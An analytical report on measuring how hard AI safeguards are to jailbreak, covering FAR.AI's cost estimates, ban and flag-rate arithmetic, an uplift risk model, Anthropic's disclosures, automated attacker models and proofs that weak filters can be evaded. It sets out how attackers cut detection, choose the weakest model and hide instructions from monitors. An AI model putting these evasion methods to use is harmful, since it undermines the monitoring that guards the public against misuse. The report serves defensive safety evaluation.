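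Each dollar figure is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so the researchers also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. That estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, with biology excluded. It includes about a hundred test requests to confirm that a promising jailbreak is reliable. Many attackers would skip this check and start using the jailbreak.

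The two methods can give different dollar estimates. FAR.AI's launch note, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, the lowest for that model. The one-at-a-time estimate is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where random search worked. The estimates likely differ because a simple average counts near-copies of one jailbreak as separate finds, while the other method corrects for them.

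The launch note also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The full report doesn't support this, because random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. All four services blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, whereas Grok and Gemini blocked few or none in most other domains. This suggests separate filters help, although the judges also missed a third of the real successes in biology, more than in any other domain.

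### What expert guidance added

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert red-teamer's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly left out techniques that rarely work and included those with a good record. The expert's combinations were most effective in the same places as the random ones, so expertise seems to have made the search more efficient without revealing a different kind of weakness.

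Skill therefore saves an attacker a lot of queries. The first round alone used 40 requests per combination, or 40,000 for the random set and 20,000 for the expert's. On Grok 4.5, this works out to at least 635 requests per universal jailbreak for the random search and 52 for the expert's. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a monitor would have a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one of the 635 requests, but only a 41% chance of flagging at least one of the 52. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't include the red-teamer's pay or the years it took to learn what works.

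Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can spread the cost of the search over many answers. The evasion cost is what an attacker spends getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests fulfilled. With a universal jailbreak, it is roughly

evasion cost in calls = calls spent searching + n / q

where n is the number of answers needed and q is the share of requests on which the jailbreak works. At 635 calls for the search and a q of 75%, 100 answers cost about 770 calls, or 7.7 each. A thousand answers cost about 2 calls each. Someone who gets the jailbreak from a public forum pays nothing for the search and needs about 133 calls for 100 answers. The developer's measured cost is out of date as soon as that happens, unless it patches the jailbreak quickly.

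### How a test with no successes gives a lower bound

No universal jailbreak turned up for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 1,000 failures don't show that none exists. In their Appendix B, Timm and colleagues use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share r of all combinations worked, the chance of testing N at random and finding none would be (1 − r)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives

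r ≈ 3 / N

For N = 1,000, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to test at least 333 on average. The researchers multiplied a minimum of this kind by the cost of testing each combination to get a lower bound of about $14,200 on the attacker's cost.

That bound depends heavily on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change to the models. The report gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which random search failed, so the figure can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. The figure is also the same whether or not the attacker screens out bad combinations first, although screening makes the search several times cheaper wherever jailbreaks are known to exist.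 The bound should be treated as a rough figure for one method of attack. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI tested fixed prompts, some with a scripted follow-up. The most important omission was methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. We can therefore learn little from the $14,200 figure about an attacker who uses them.

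The costs also cover only calls to the service, not replacing banned accounts, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Because calls are priced at the developer's rates, a company could appear more secure by charging more. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, but the average cost was 4.8 times as high on Gemini, partly because its calls cost more.

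Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help anyone cause harm. They also tested chat answers, not agents carrying out tasks. These limits affect the dollar figures more than the ranking, which stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

The results date from July 2026, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust than its earlier models, but as FAR.AI points out in its launch note, such comparisons show that a developer has improved, not how its model compares with other developers' models. A new version also doesn't always improve in every domain. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other domains.

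### Attackers can choose the weakest developer

Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. If several models are good enough for the job, the attacker's cost is the lowest among them, not the average:

attacker's cost = lowest evasion cost among the models that can do the work

By FAR.AI's figures, a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for either of the two strongest models, at least 245 times as much. Further improvements to Claude's safeguards would not stop an attacker who can get the same help from Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues for a minimum standard that every leading model should meet, using defences that some developers already run.

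Strong safeguards on one model still help when that model can do something the others can't. The leaderboard doesn't test for such differences, so the easiest model to jailbreak may not be capable enough for a particular harm. Switching models also takes time, and each failed attempt gives another developer a chance to report the attacker. The argument that attackers can switch models is also weaker for biology, where random search failed on all four models.

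### Hours of human effort

Researchers mostly measured the effort of jailbreaking in hours before they began estimating its cost in money. In early 2025, Anthropic offered a bounty to anyone who could break a prototype of its safeguards. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and one found a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700 hours is the total for everyone who took part, including people with little skill, so it doesn't measure how long the successful person needed to find a universal jailbreak. A single success is also very weak evidence about the average time per jailbreak. Even if every hour were equally productive, the 95% range would run from about 660 hours to more than 140,000.

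In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its own experts had taken about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but seven hours is still one working day for someone with the right skills. The difference from 3,700 hours is mostly due to who was doing the work, although the safeguards and the tests also differed.

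Red-team hours are most useful when similar people attack successive models under the same rules. They are a poor measure of the resources an attack requires when software searches for it. Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on red-team hours, so it needs a separate measure for automated attacks.

### When money and queries disagree

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an automated search for jailbreaks cost a few hundred dollars and took more than 600,000 queries, using accounts exempt from bans. The search cost about as much as finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's test, but probably took a few hundred times as many queries.

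A limit on money would not prevent such a search. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model has just under $30,000, which would pay for almost a hundred searches at $300 each. A limit on flagged queries might stop the first search, because a monitor that flagged just one query in a thousand would produce about 600 flags over 600,000 queries.

Whether those flags stop anyone depends on what each one costs the attacker. If every flag leads to a ban and the attacker buys a new account each time, the total cost is

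N × (c + f × a)

where N is the number of queries, c is the price of a query, f is the share that the monitor flags, and a is the price of an account. The next table uses the invented account price of $50 from earlier sections, and $300 as the price of the queries in the institute's search.

| Search | Price of the queries alone | Total if the monitor flags 0.1% | Total if the monitor flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
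| FAR.AI's random search on Grok 4.5, 635 queries | $58 | about $90 | about $1,650 |
| AI Security Institute's search, 600,000 queries | $300 | about $30,000 | about $1.5 million |

At a flag rate of 0.1%, bans multiply the cost of the longer search by about a hundred, putting it just beyond the novice's budget, but add only about $32 to the cost of the shorter one. Even at a flag rate of 5%, the novice could easily afford the shorter search, so strict limits on flagged queries work much better against methods that need a huge number of queries.

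The calculation also fails if accounts are cheap or a ban comes only after several flags. At three flags per ban and a flag rate of 0.1%, the longer search would cost about $10,000, which the novice could again afford. Searching on a private mock-up first would also avoid most of the flags. A developer should therefore record how many queries, flags and bans each successful jailbreak took, and how much money, and run at least some tests with its normal bans switched on.

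## Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

A safeguard that takes an attacker 40 extra days to get around might prevent most attacks or very few, depending on how long attackers will persist. This matters because, as AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, a developer can measure how well its safeguards hold but also needs to know what measurement is good enough for a given level of risk. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which AISI helped to write, gives one way to find out. The developer picks a threshold for expected harm, such as a number of deaths or dollars per year. It then measures how much extra time attackers need because of the safeguards and converts that time into expected harm.

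### Measuring the delay

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of one route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally hard on both.

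A paid red team then tries to get the requests answered. It consists of contractors with a record of evading safeguards and members of the public who earn bounties. The contractors get a wage plus a performance bonus, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the company, since they would profit from a successful release. They may word a request however they like, take the requests in any order, and use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale.

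Testers get a score for each answer they submit and can try again after five minutes. A real attacker gets no score and might discover a mistake only after weeks of failed laboratory work. The testers should therefore be faster than a real novice, which makes the developer's estimate of risk err on the high side.

The result is an evasion-cost curve for each tester, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past safeguards. Bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, instead of banning them, and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use, such as using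 a stolen identity.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester takes 10 days to get 100 requests answered and triggers five bans, and that the second team needs six days to get each new account. The evasion time is 10 + 5 × 6 = 40 days. The identity checks account for 30 of those days, so if attackers could buy a new account in an hour, the evasion time would fall to about 10 days.

### The uplift model

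Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time t, and f(t) is the probability density of the time attackers are willing to put in. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, whether they give up quickly or continue for years.

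The model uses three versions of p(t): p_none for a world without the AI assistant, p_pre for the assistant with no safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with safeguards. The uplift U is the harm the assistant adds:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre where its definitions require p_none. This must be a mistake, because the printed version would give a negative uplift for any safeguard that delayed attackers.

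One more equation connects the red team's results to p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total number of days spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days before the attacker reaches the same chance of success.

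For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 requests, makes 10 a day, and must spend another 40 days evading safeguards. The project takes 10 days without safeguards and 50 days with them. If the time attackers persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the share who last at least t days is e^(−t/30), which is 72% at 10 days and 19% at 50.

To estimate harm from these shares, suppose that 20 people try each year, that anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success, and that each success causes $100 million of damage. Suppose too that the project would take 90 days without the assistant. The last row of the table adds a universal jailbreak that cuts the evasion time to two days.

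| Situation | Days needed | Share who last long enough | Expected damage per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 5% | $5 million | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 72% | $72 million | $67 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 19% | $19 million | $14 million |
| Safeguards after a universal jailbreak | 12 | 67% | $67 million | $62 million |

With a threshold of $20 million of added damage per year, the developer could release the assistant with its safeguards, but the jailbreak would push the damage far above that threshold.

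These results depend heavily on how long attackers persist. If the mean is 90 days instead of 30, the safeguards reduce the share of attackers who last long enough from 89% to only 57%, and prevent just over a third of the harm instead of three quarters. A few very determined people can also matter more than the average. Suppose nine attackers in ten last 10 days on average and the tenth lasts 210. The mean is still 30 days, but 3.9% of attackers would complete a 200-day project, compared with 0.13% under the exponential distribution. Clymer and colleagues would estimate f(t) by surveying experts, who have very few real attempts to base an estimate on.

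The average evasion time can also mislead a developer. If half of attackers get past the safeguards at once and the other half need 80 days, the average is still 40 days, but 38% of attackers keep trying long enough to succeed instead of 19%. E(r) in the model is therefore a random quantity, estimated from the curves of many testers.

The probability of success is hard to measure too. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. But every participant made at least one critical error, so neither score is a probability of success. Experts would still have to judge how much a better plan improves someone's chances over months of real work.

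The equations also give a negative uplift when safeguards are very good. If evasion took 200 days, the calculated risk would be lower than with no assistant at all. That would require attackers to keep struggling with the safeguards when they could finish sooner on their own. Some might do this, but a developer shouldn't count on it and should treat a negative uplift as zero.

### How quickly the developer has to respond

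The red team keeps working after the assistant's release. If the risk predicted from its latest results exceeds the threshold, the developer has one month to correct the problem. It might patch the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a service on which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. Attackers start at random times. Those who are partway through keep the progress they have made and continue as fast as they would with no safeguards. In this simulation, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month correction period was short enough. The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, however, so the full condition is

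time to notice + time to correct < time until risk crosses the threshold

With the simulated figures, the developer has up to two months to notice the jailbreak.

The three months would change with the inputs, especially how long the project takes when nothing slows the attacker down. Building a biological weapon involves months of laboratory work, so even an attacker with a perfect jailbreak can't finish in the first few weeks. In the invented example, by contrast, a new attacker would finish 12 days after the jailbreak appeared. Someone halfway through the 50 days would need six more days instead of 25. Many people at different stages would finish at about the same time, so a correction period of one month would be far too long.

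The gap between the current risk and the threshold also matters, because a developer that releases an assistant at $14 million of uplift against a limit of $20 million has little room for anything to go wrong. If something does, the risk will rise faster the more people are already at work and the more willing they are to continue. The simulation holds the number of attempts constant, although news of a working jailbreak could easily attract more people.

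### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can still make all six conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk, though this is harder for some assumptions than for others.

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. An attacker would more likely drop the requests that the safeguards block best and find those answers elsewhere. Suppose that getting 60 of the example's 100 requests past the safeguards takes only five days, and the other 40 take the remaining 35. If the attacker can get those 40 answers from textbooks and an open-weight model in 10 days, the project takes 6 + 5 + 10 = 21 days. Half of attackers last that long, compared with 19% in the original calculation.

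Clymer and colleagues let red-team testers use the internet and other models, but the answers they submit have to come from the protected assistant. The test therefore wouldn't capture attackers who use the assistant for help but get the final answer elsewhere. A developer could fix this by also running a test that accepts answers from any source, and comparing the result with what the same people achieve without the assistant.

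A related assumption, that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more, also affects how the developer tests patching. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but in the red-team test it updates them after every three fulfilled requests if that comes sooner. Clymer and colleagues justify this by judging that a novice can't use more than three answers in a day. If that's wrong, the test makes patching look better than it is, because a real attacker with a working jailbreak could collect 100 answers before the next daily update.

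An agent that does the work itself makes this more likely. If the attacker in the example could use 100 answers a day, the project would take 41 days with safeguards, and 25% of attackers would persist long enough to finish, instead of 19%. After the jailbreak it would take three days, and 90% would finish. Faster work matters much more once the safeguards fail, because until then evasion takes most of the time.

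The estimate also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. An assistant could also persuade more people that a project is feasible, or help them choose a more damaging target. If it doubled the number of attempts in the example from 20 to 40, the expected damage with safeguards would rise from $19 million to $38 million. Subtracting the $5 million expected without the assistant leaves an uplift of $33 million, well over the threshold, even though the safeguards delayed each attacker as planned. The developer can allow for this by assuming more attempts in the world with the assistant, but no red team can measure how many more to assume.

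Counting only time can also overstate the risk. In this model, a ban delays the attacker by a few days, but a referral to the police might end the attempt and discourage other people from trying. Because the model includes only time, a developer would also need to convert the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak into days for someone with a novice's income.

Two further assumptions are that the number of attempts per year is fixed, with start dates spread evenly, and that attempts are independent. But attackers copy each other, so if one publishes a jailbreak, the evasion time falls for everyone at once. The long-run average might still be about right, but successes would come in clusters, and the developer would have less time to react to each one.

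The remaining assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, which is also the minimum time that counts as an attempt. The invented example violates this assumption because the project takes only 10 days without safeguards. If the developer counted only people willing to spend at least two weeks, all of them would last long enough without safeguards, and 30% would last long enough with safeguards. As AI models get faster, more projects will take less than two weeks, and a developer that kept the two-week minimum would leave out the fastest attacks.

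### Harms that need few requests or little time

Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests. An attacker who needs one answer can concentrate on a single request, and a patch the next day comes too late. They also leave fast harms as an open problem, since the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. An agent breaking into a company in an afternoon is one such harm, and so is a search that finds one very valuable security flaw.

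Anthropic built its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons to stop universal jailbreaks. These protections aren't meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only some requests, or to keep people from learning single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

Risk is also hard to estimate for crimes with many possible methods, because no set of test requests can represent every method. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks closest to harmless work, such as writing the kinds of malware that most resemble ordinary software. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

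### A model of computer crime in which AI changes more than time

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, let AI affect every part of the calculation:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The product of the first two factors is the a in Clymer and colleagues' formula. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the total would be 1.5⁴, or about five times, as high. A model in which AI changed only the chance of success would show a rise of only 50%.

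To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Every step has to succeed, so small improvements to each step compound. In an invented example, if an attack has 14 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 23% of the time. If AI raises each step to 95%, the whole attack succeeds 49% of the time. Estimators are told the hardest task that an AI can do on two tests of hacking ability, and then judge how much such an AI would help with each step.

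The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of nine scenarios, which ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In some scenarios, AI mostly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mostly affected the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. This is evidence against the assumption that only time changes, at least for computer crime.

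It is weak evidence, however, because most of the estimates came from language models. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and language models simulating experts estimated it in the other eight. The models also assessed the ransomware scenario, where the humans expected a much larger rise in risk than the models did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two scenarios in which AI lowered the estimated risk may partly reflect how the models narrowed the ranges they were given. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

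They also leave safeguards out, arguing that determined attackers could jailbreak even the leading models. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The uplift model could be used to estimate such a factor. In the invented example, safeguards reduce the share of attackers who last long enough from 72% to 19%, which amounts to multiplying the risk by 0.26. Combining the two models would let a developer count both the extra attackers that AI attracts and those who give up because of safeguards, but the result would carry the uncertainty of both models.

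### How Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning

Anthropic makes a similar argument, without the equations, in its February 2026 risk report. It expects that non-experts would need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months to build a known biological weapon. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't make the model's answers worse. On this basis, it rated the risk from its models as "very low but not negligible".

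Anthropic measures how often such a jailbreak is available instead of how long it takes to find one. It had forecast that one would be publicly known on at most 10 to 20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had become public since May 2025, although testers had found some privately.

Availability matters most if the attacker needs help at unpredictable moments. If help is available on only one day in ten, chosen at random, someone who needs an answer every few days would be stuck most of the time. Someone who can save up questions would wait about 10 days on average. In the invented example, 51% of attackers would still be trying after a 10-day delay, compared with 19% after a 40-day delay. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might be able to get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It thinks this is less likely to work than months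 of guidance, and says it has less confidence in its safeguards if that judgment is wrong.

The company's bounty programme resembles the red team in the safety case. More than 100 people take part each month, and it pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice. But the participants work on only eight biological questions, far too few to cover every stage of a weapons project. A seller could also earn more by selling the same jailbreak to several buyers, although each sale makes it more likely that someone reports it.

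Other Anthropic disclosures affect estimates of the evasion time and the correction period. The company took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found. It has also put less emphasis on checking conversations afterward, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. If fewer attackers lose their accounts as a result, bans will add less delay, and they accounted for 30 of the 40 days in the invented example. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from the filters, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. An attacker who stole one of those users' access keys would have almost no safeguards left to evade.

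Clymer and colleagues' argument also requires the safeguards to stay switched on, and their main support for this is the developer's own commitments. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, revealed that safeguards had been off on one route to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's human feedback platforms ran without biological weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. They were contractors rather than anonymous customers, and may not have included anyone who wanted a weapon. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for this risk, though not above "low".

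The gap lasted eleven months, whereas the simulated developer had two months to notice a failure and one to correct it. Anthropic had described regular tests of whether Amazon's, Google's and its own services all blocked the same requests, but those tests didn't reveal the problem. A promise to fix problems within a month of finding them doesn't limit how long they last. To limit that, a developer would have to send test requests through every route to its models, including the ones its contractors use, often enough to notice a failure within weeks.

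## Testing whether people can still get past more capable models

A developer that measures its safeguards in hours of human effort needs to know how long the result will stay valid. If models keep improving and people don't, red teams may eventually stop finding jailbreaks. Real attackers might then fail too, or they might succeed with help that the red team lacked.

### The capability-gap study

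*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tests how an attacker's success depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacker and the target model. The researchers used language models as the attackers, which let them vary the attacker's ability. The paper's 2026 revision covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs and 29 targets. The attackers used four methods that resemble how a person tries to talk a model into something. They had up to 25 tries at eliciting each of 50 harmful behaviours, and the researchers counted the best try.

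The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and compared scores on a logit scale:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

This scale stretches differences between high scores. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, while a rise from 95% to 98% counts as 0.95 because it removes more than half of the remaining errors.

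More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success follows an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + k × gap))

where c sets how well an evenly matched attacker does and k sets how steep the curve is. To forecast how people will do, Panfilov and colleagues treated a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, or 2.18 on the logit scale. The table shows what such a forecast looks like with invented values of c = 0 and k = 2.

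| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap for the human | Requests answered within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.79 | 83% |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | 49% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 18% |
| 0.98 | −1.72 | 3% |

If the forecast is right, people working alone will find future models much harder to jailbreak. But these percentages depend on the limit of 25 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, someone with 250 tries would get the target at 0.95 to answer 86% of requests and the target at 0.98 to answer 27%. Those figures are probably too high, because some requests will fail no matter how many times the attacker tries.

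Each extra try also gives a monitor another chance to flag the attacker, so a wider capability gap protects a service much more if it bans flagged users than if it lets them keep trying.

### Whether the forecast applies to people

The forecast's main weakness is that the study used models in place of human attackers. A score on an academic test is a poor guide to how good someone is at jailbreaking, and the forecast depends heavily on which score is assigned to a person. Against the target that scores 0.95, the invented curve gives a person a 50% success rate if their attacking skill corresponds to a score of 0.95, but only 4% if it corresponds to 0.80. The study can't show which score fits an experienced red-teamer.

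Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro. This suggests that understanding how people argue may matter more to an attacker than knowing, for example, physics. A person could be very good at understanding how people argue and still score badly on the test as a whole.

The test also has a ceiling. If 3% of its official answers were wrong (an invented figure), even a perfect model would score only about 97%. The gap for the human attacker could never fall much below −1.3, however much models improved, so the curve would provide no evidence about what happens beyond that point.

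Four early models didn't fit the trend, so something besides general ability affects how easily an attacker can jailbreak a model. The study also left out attacks that don't resemble human persuasion, such as the automated search that took 600,000 queries, and a weak attacker may do better with those. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have trained attacking models with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger ones, so a threat model based only on general ability would leave out some effective attackers.

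The best evidence against the forecast comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers. He found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributed the large improvements, including the fortyfold increase in the time his colleagues needed, to developers' investment in separate classifiers and additional training.

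These findings could both be true. If expert attackers were still well ahead of every model that Davies considered, all of those models would sit on the flat upper part of the S-shaped curve, where small differences in ability hardly matter, and the sharp fall would come later. But this explanation could be used to defend the forecast against any evidence collected so far, and a developer shouldn't rely on a fall that nobody has yet observed with human attackers.

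There is little direct evidence on whether people find more capable models harder to break. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* notes that an early study by Ganguli and colleagues found larger models harder for human red teams to break, but compared only three model sizes. The British government's summary of two years of official testing, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. It seems reasonable to expect unaided people to find jailbreaking harder over time, mostly because developers are working to prevent it, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they will soon be unable to do it at all.

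### Attackers who use a model

Less reassuringly, the same study also suggests that if stronger models are better attackers, someone who can direct a strong model that lacks working safeguards is no longer limited by their own skill.

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can jailbreak other models without human help. In some cases they succeeded against models of their own generation. The survey gives an overall success rate of 97% for that study, but this figure doesn't show how often each pairing of attacker and target succeeded.

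Training a model specifically to attack can make it even more effective. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an internal model that learned by attacking a group of defending models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI compared it with human red-teamers in scenarios that differed from those in its training. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

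These attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or file to take over someone else's AI agent, so the percentages may not carry over to misuse. Still, the human results alone would have made GPT-5.1 look far safer than it was, which shows that a red team's failure can reflect the limits of the people in it.

In tests of stealing data from a programming agent, GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5, an ordinary model that OpenAI had simply instructed to attack. An MMLU-Pro score would not reflect the effect of GPT-Red's extra training. OpenAI says in *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* that its automated attacker also naturally becomes more capable as the underlying models do.

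How much this changes the forecast depends on how far the attacker's model lags behind the target. Suppose a target starts level with the human and gains 0.05 on the logit scale every month (an invented rate). On the invented curve, an unaided person's success rate falls from 50% to 8% after two years. A person whose model stays four months behind the target faces a constant gap of −0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. With a seven-month lag, the rate is 33%. Open-weight models have recently lagged by about that long, so the attacker's success rate may fall very little as long as those models keep pace.

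A threat model should therefore specify the best unrestricted model the attacker can run and how much computing power they can use for it, rather than treat jailbreaking skill as a fixed property of a person. An unrestricted model might be an open-weight model without its refusal training, or a commercial one the attacker has already jailbroken. FAR.AI's cheapest universal jailbreak cost $58, so even a novice could probably afford to use a weakly protected service against a better protected one.

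The limit on computing matters because it separates attackers who can use a model from those who can train one. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs, which no lone novice could match. But at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, $30,000 would rent a processor for 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous use, and that might be enough to train a very small attacker model. The target developer's logs don't show any of this computing unless the attacker queries the target, so a query limit alone doesn't cover it.

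### When the monitor is weaker than the model

Monitors run on every request, so developers usually use a smaller model to keep costs down. An attacker who couldn't get past the main model might therefore still get past the monitor. In the invented example, the person scores 0.898, below the main model's 0.95 but well above the monitor's 0.75. The comparison is rough because the capability-gap study didn't test monitors, and recognising a harmful request is easier than answering it. The attacker also has to find wording that works on both models.

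Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in computing power can defeat a monitor completely, at least in principle. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before the model receives them. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, they show that there is a model M′ and a source of harmful prompts with two properties:

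1. The harmful prompts can make M′ produce harmful output.
2. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r and keep squaring the result, t times in a row, and using more computers at once doesn't help. If a harmful instruction is locked in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can recover it. A much faster filter sees only something that looks random, and the proof shows how to make it look like an ordinary prompt.

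A filter that can't tell these attacks from benign prompts must detect them at about its false positive rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the filter has only about a 10% chance of flagging an attacker at least once in 100 such queries, compared with 99.4% at Greenblatt's 5%.

Ball and colleagues also prove results for stronger filters, but each requires something more of the model or of the harm.

| Theorem | Filter that fails | Cryptographic assumption | Special condition |
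|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks prompts and runs much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles exist | the model solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside |
| 2 | checks prompts and runs in any polynomial time | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | the model shares a secret key with the attacker |
| 3 | checks prompts and runs in any polynomial time | public-key encryption exists | the model has a public key and the matching secret key |
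| 4 | checks prompts and answers, and may run longer than the model | time-lock puzzles exist | the harm in an answer is itself hidden from any efficient filter |

These results don't show that anyone can do this to a real service. The researchers construct the model M′ for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real ones, and cite the theft of over $60 million in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to claim that a filter is unbeatable, but it isn't evidence that today's models would solve such a puzzle and obey whatever was inside.

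The theorems also assume that the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings. This is often true for an outside auditor, but not for a developer that monitors its own model. The theorems don't cover bans, identity checks or the cost of opening accounts either, so they weaken the claim that no input causes harm much more than they weaken a claim about an attacker's budget.

A developer can reduce the danger by running a strong monitor on a random sample of traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that it sends 2% of all queries to a monitor as capable as the main model, and that this monitor recognises 90% of harmful queries. Even if the cheap monitor misses everything, each harmful query has a 1.8% chance of being detected, and someone who sends 100 of them has an 84% chance of being caught. If the strong monitor costs as much to run as the main model, the sample adds about 2% to the cost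 of the service. Sending the strong monitor only the queries that the cheap one flags wouldn't have the same effect, because an attack that gets past the cheap monitor would never reach the strong one.

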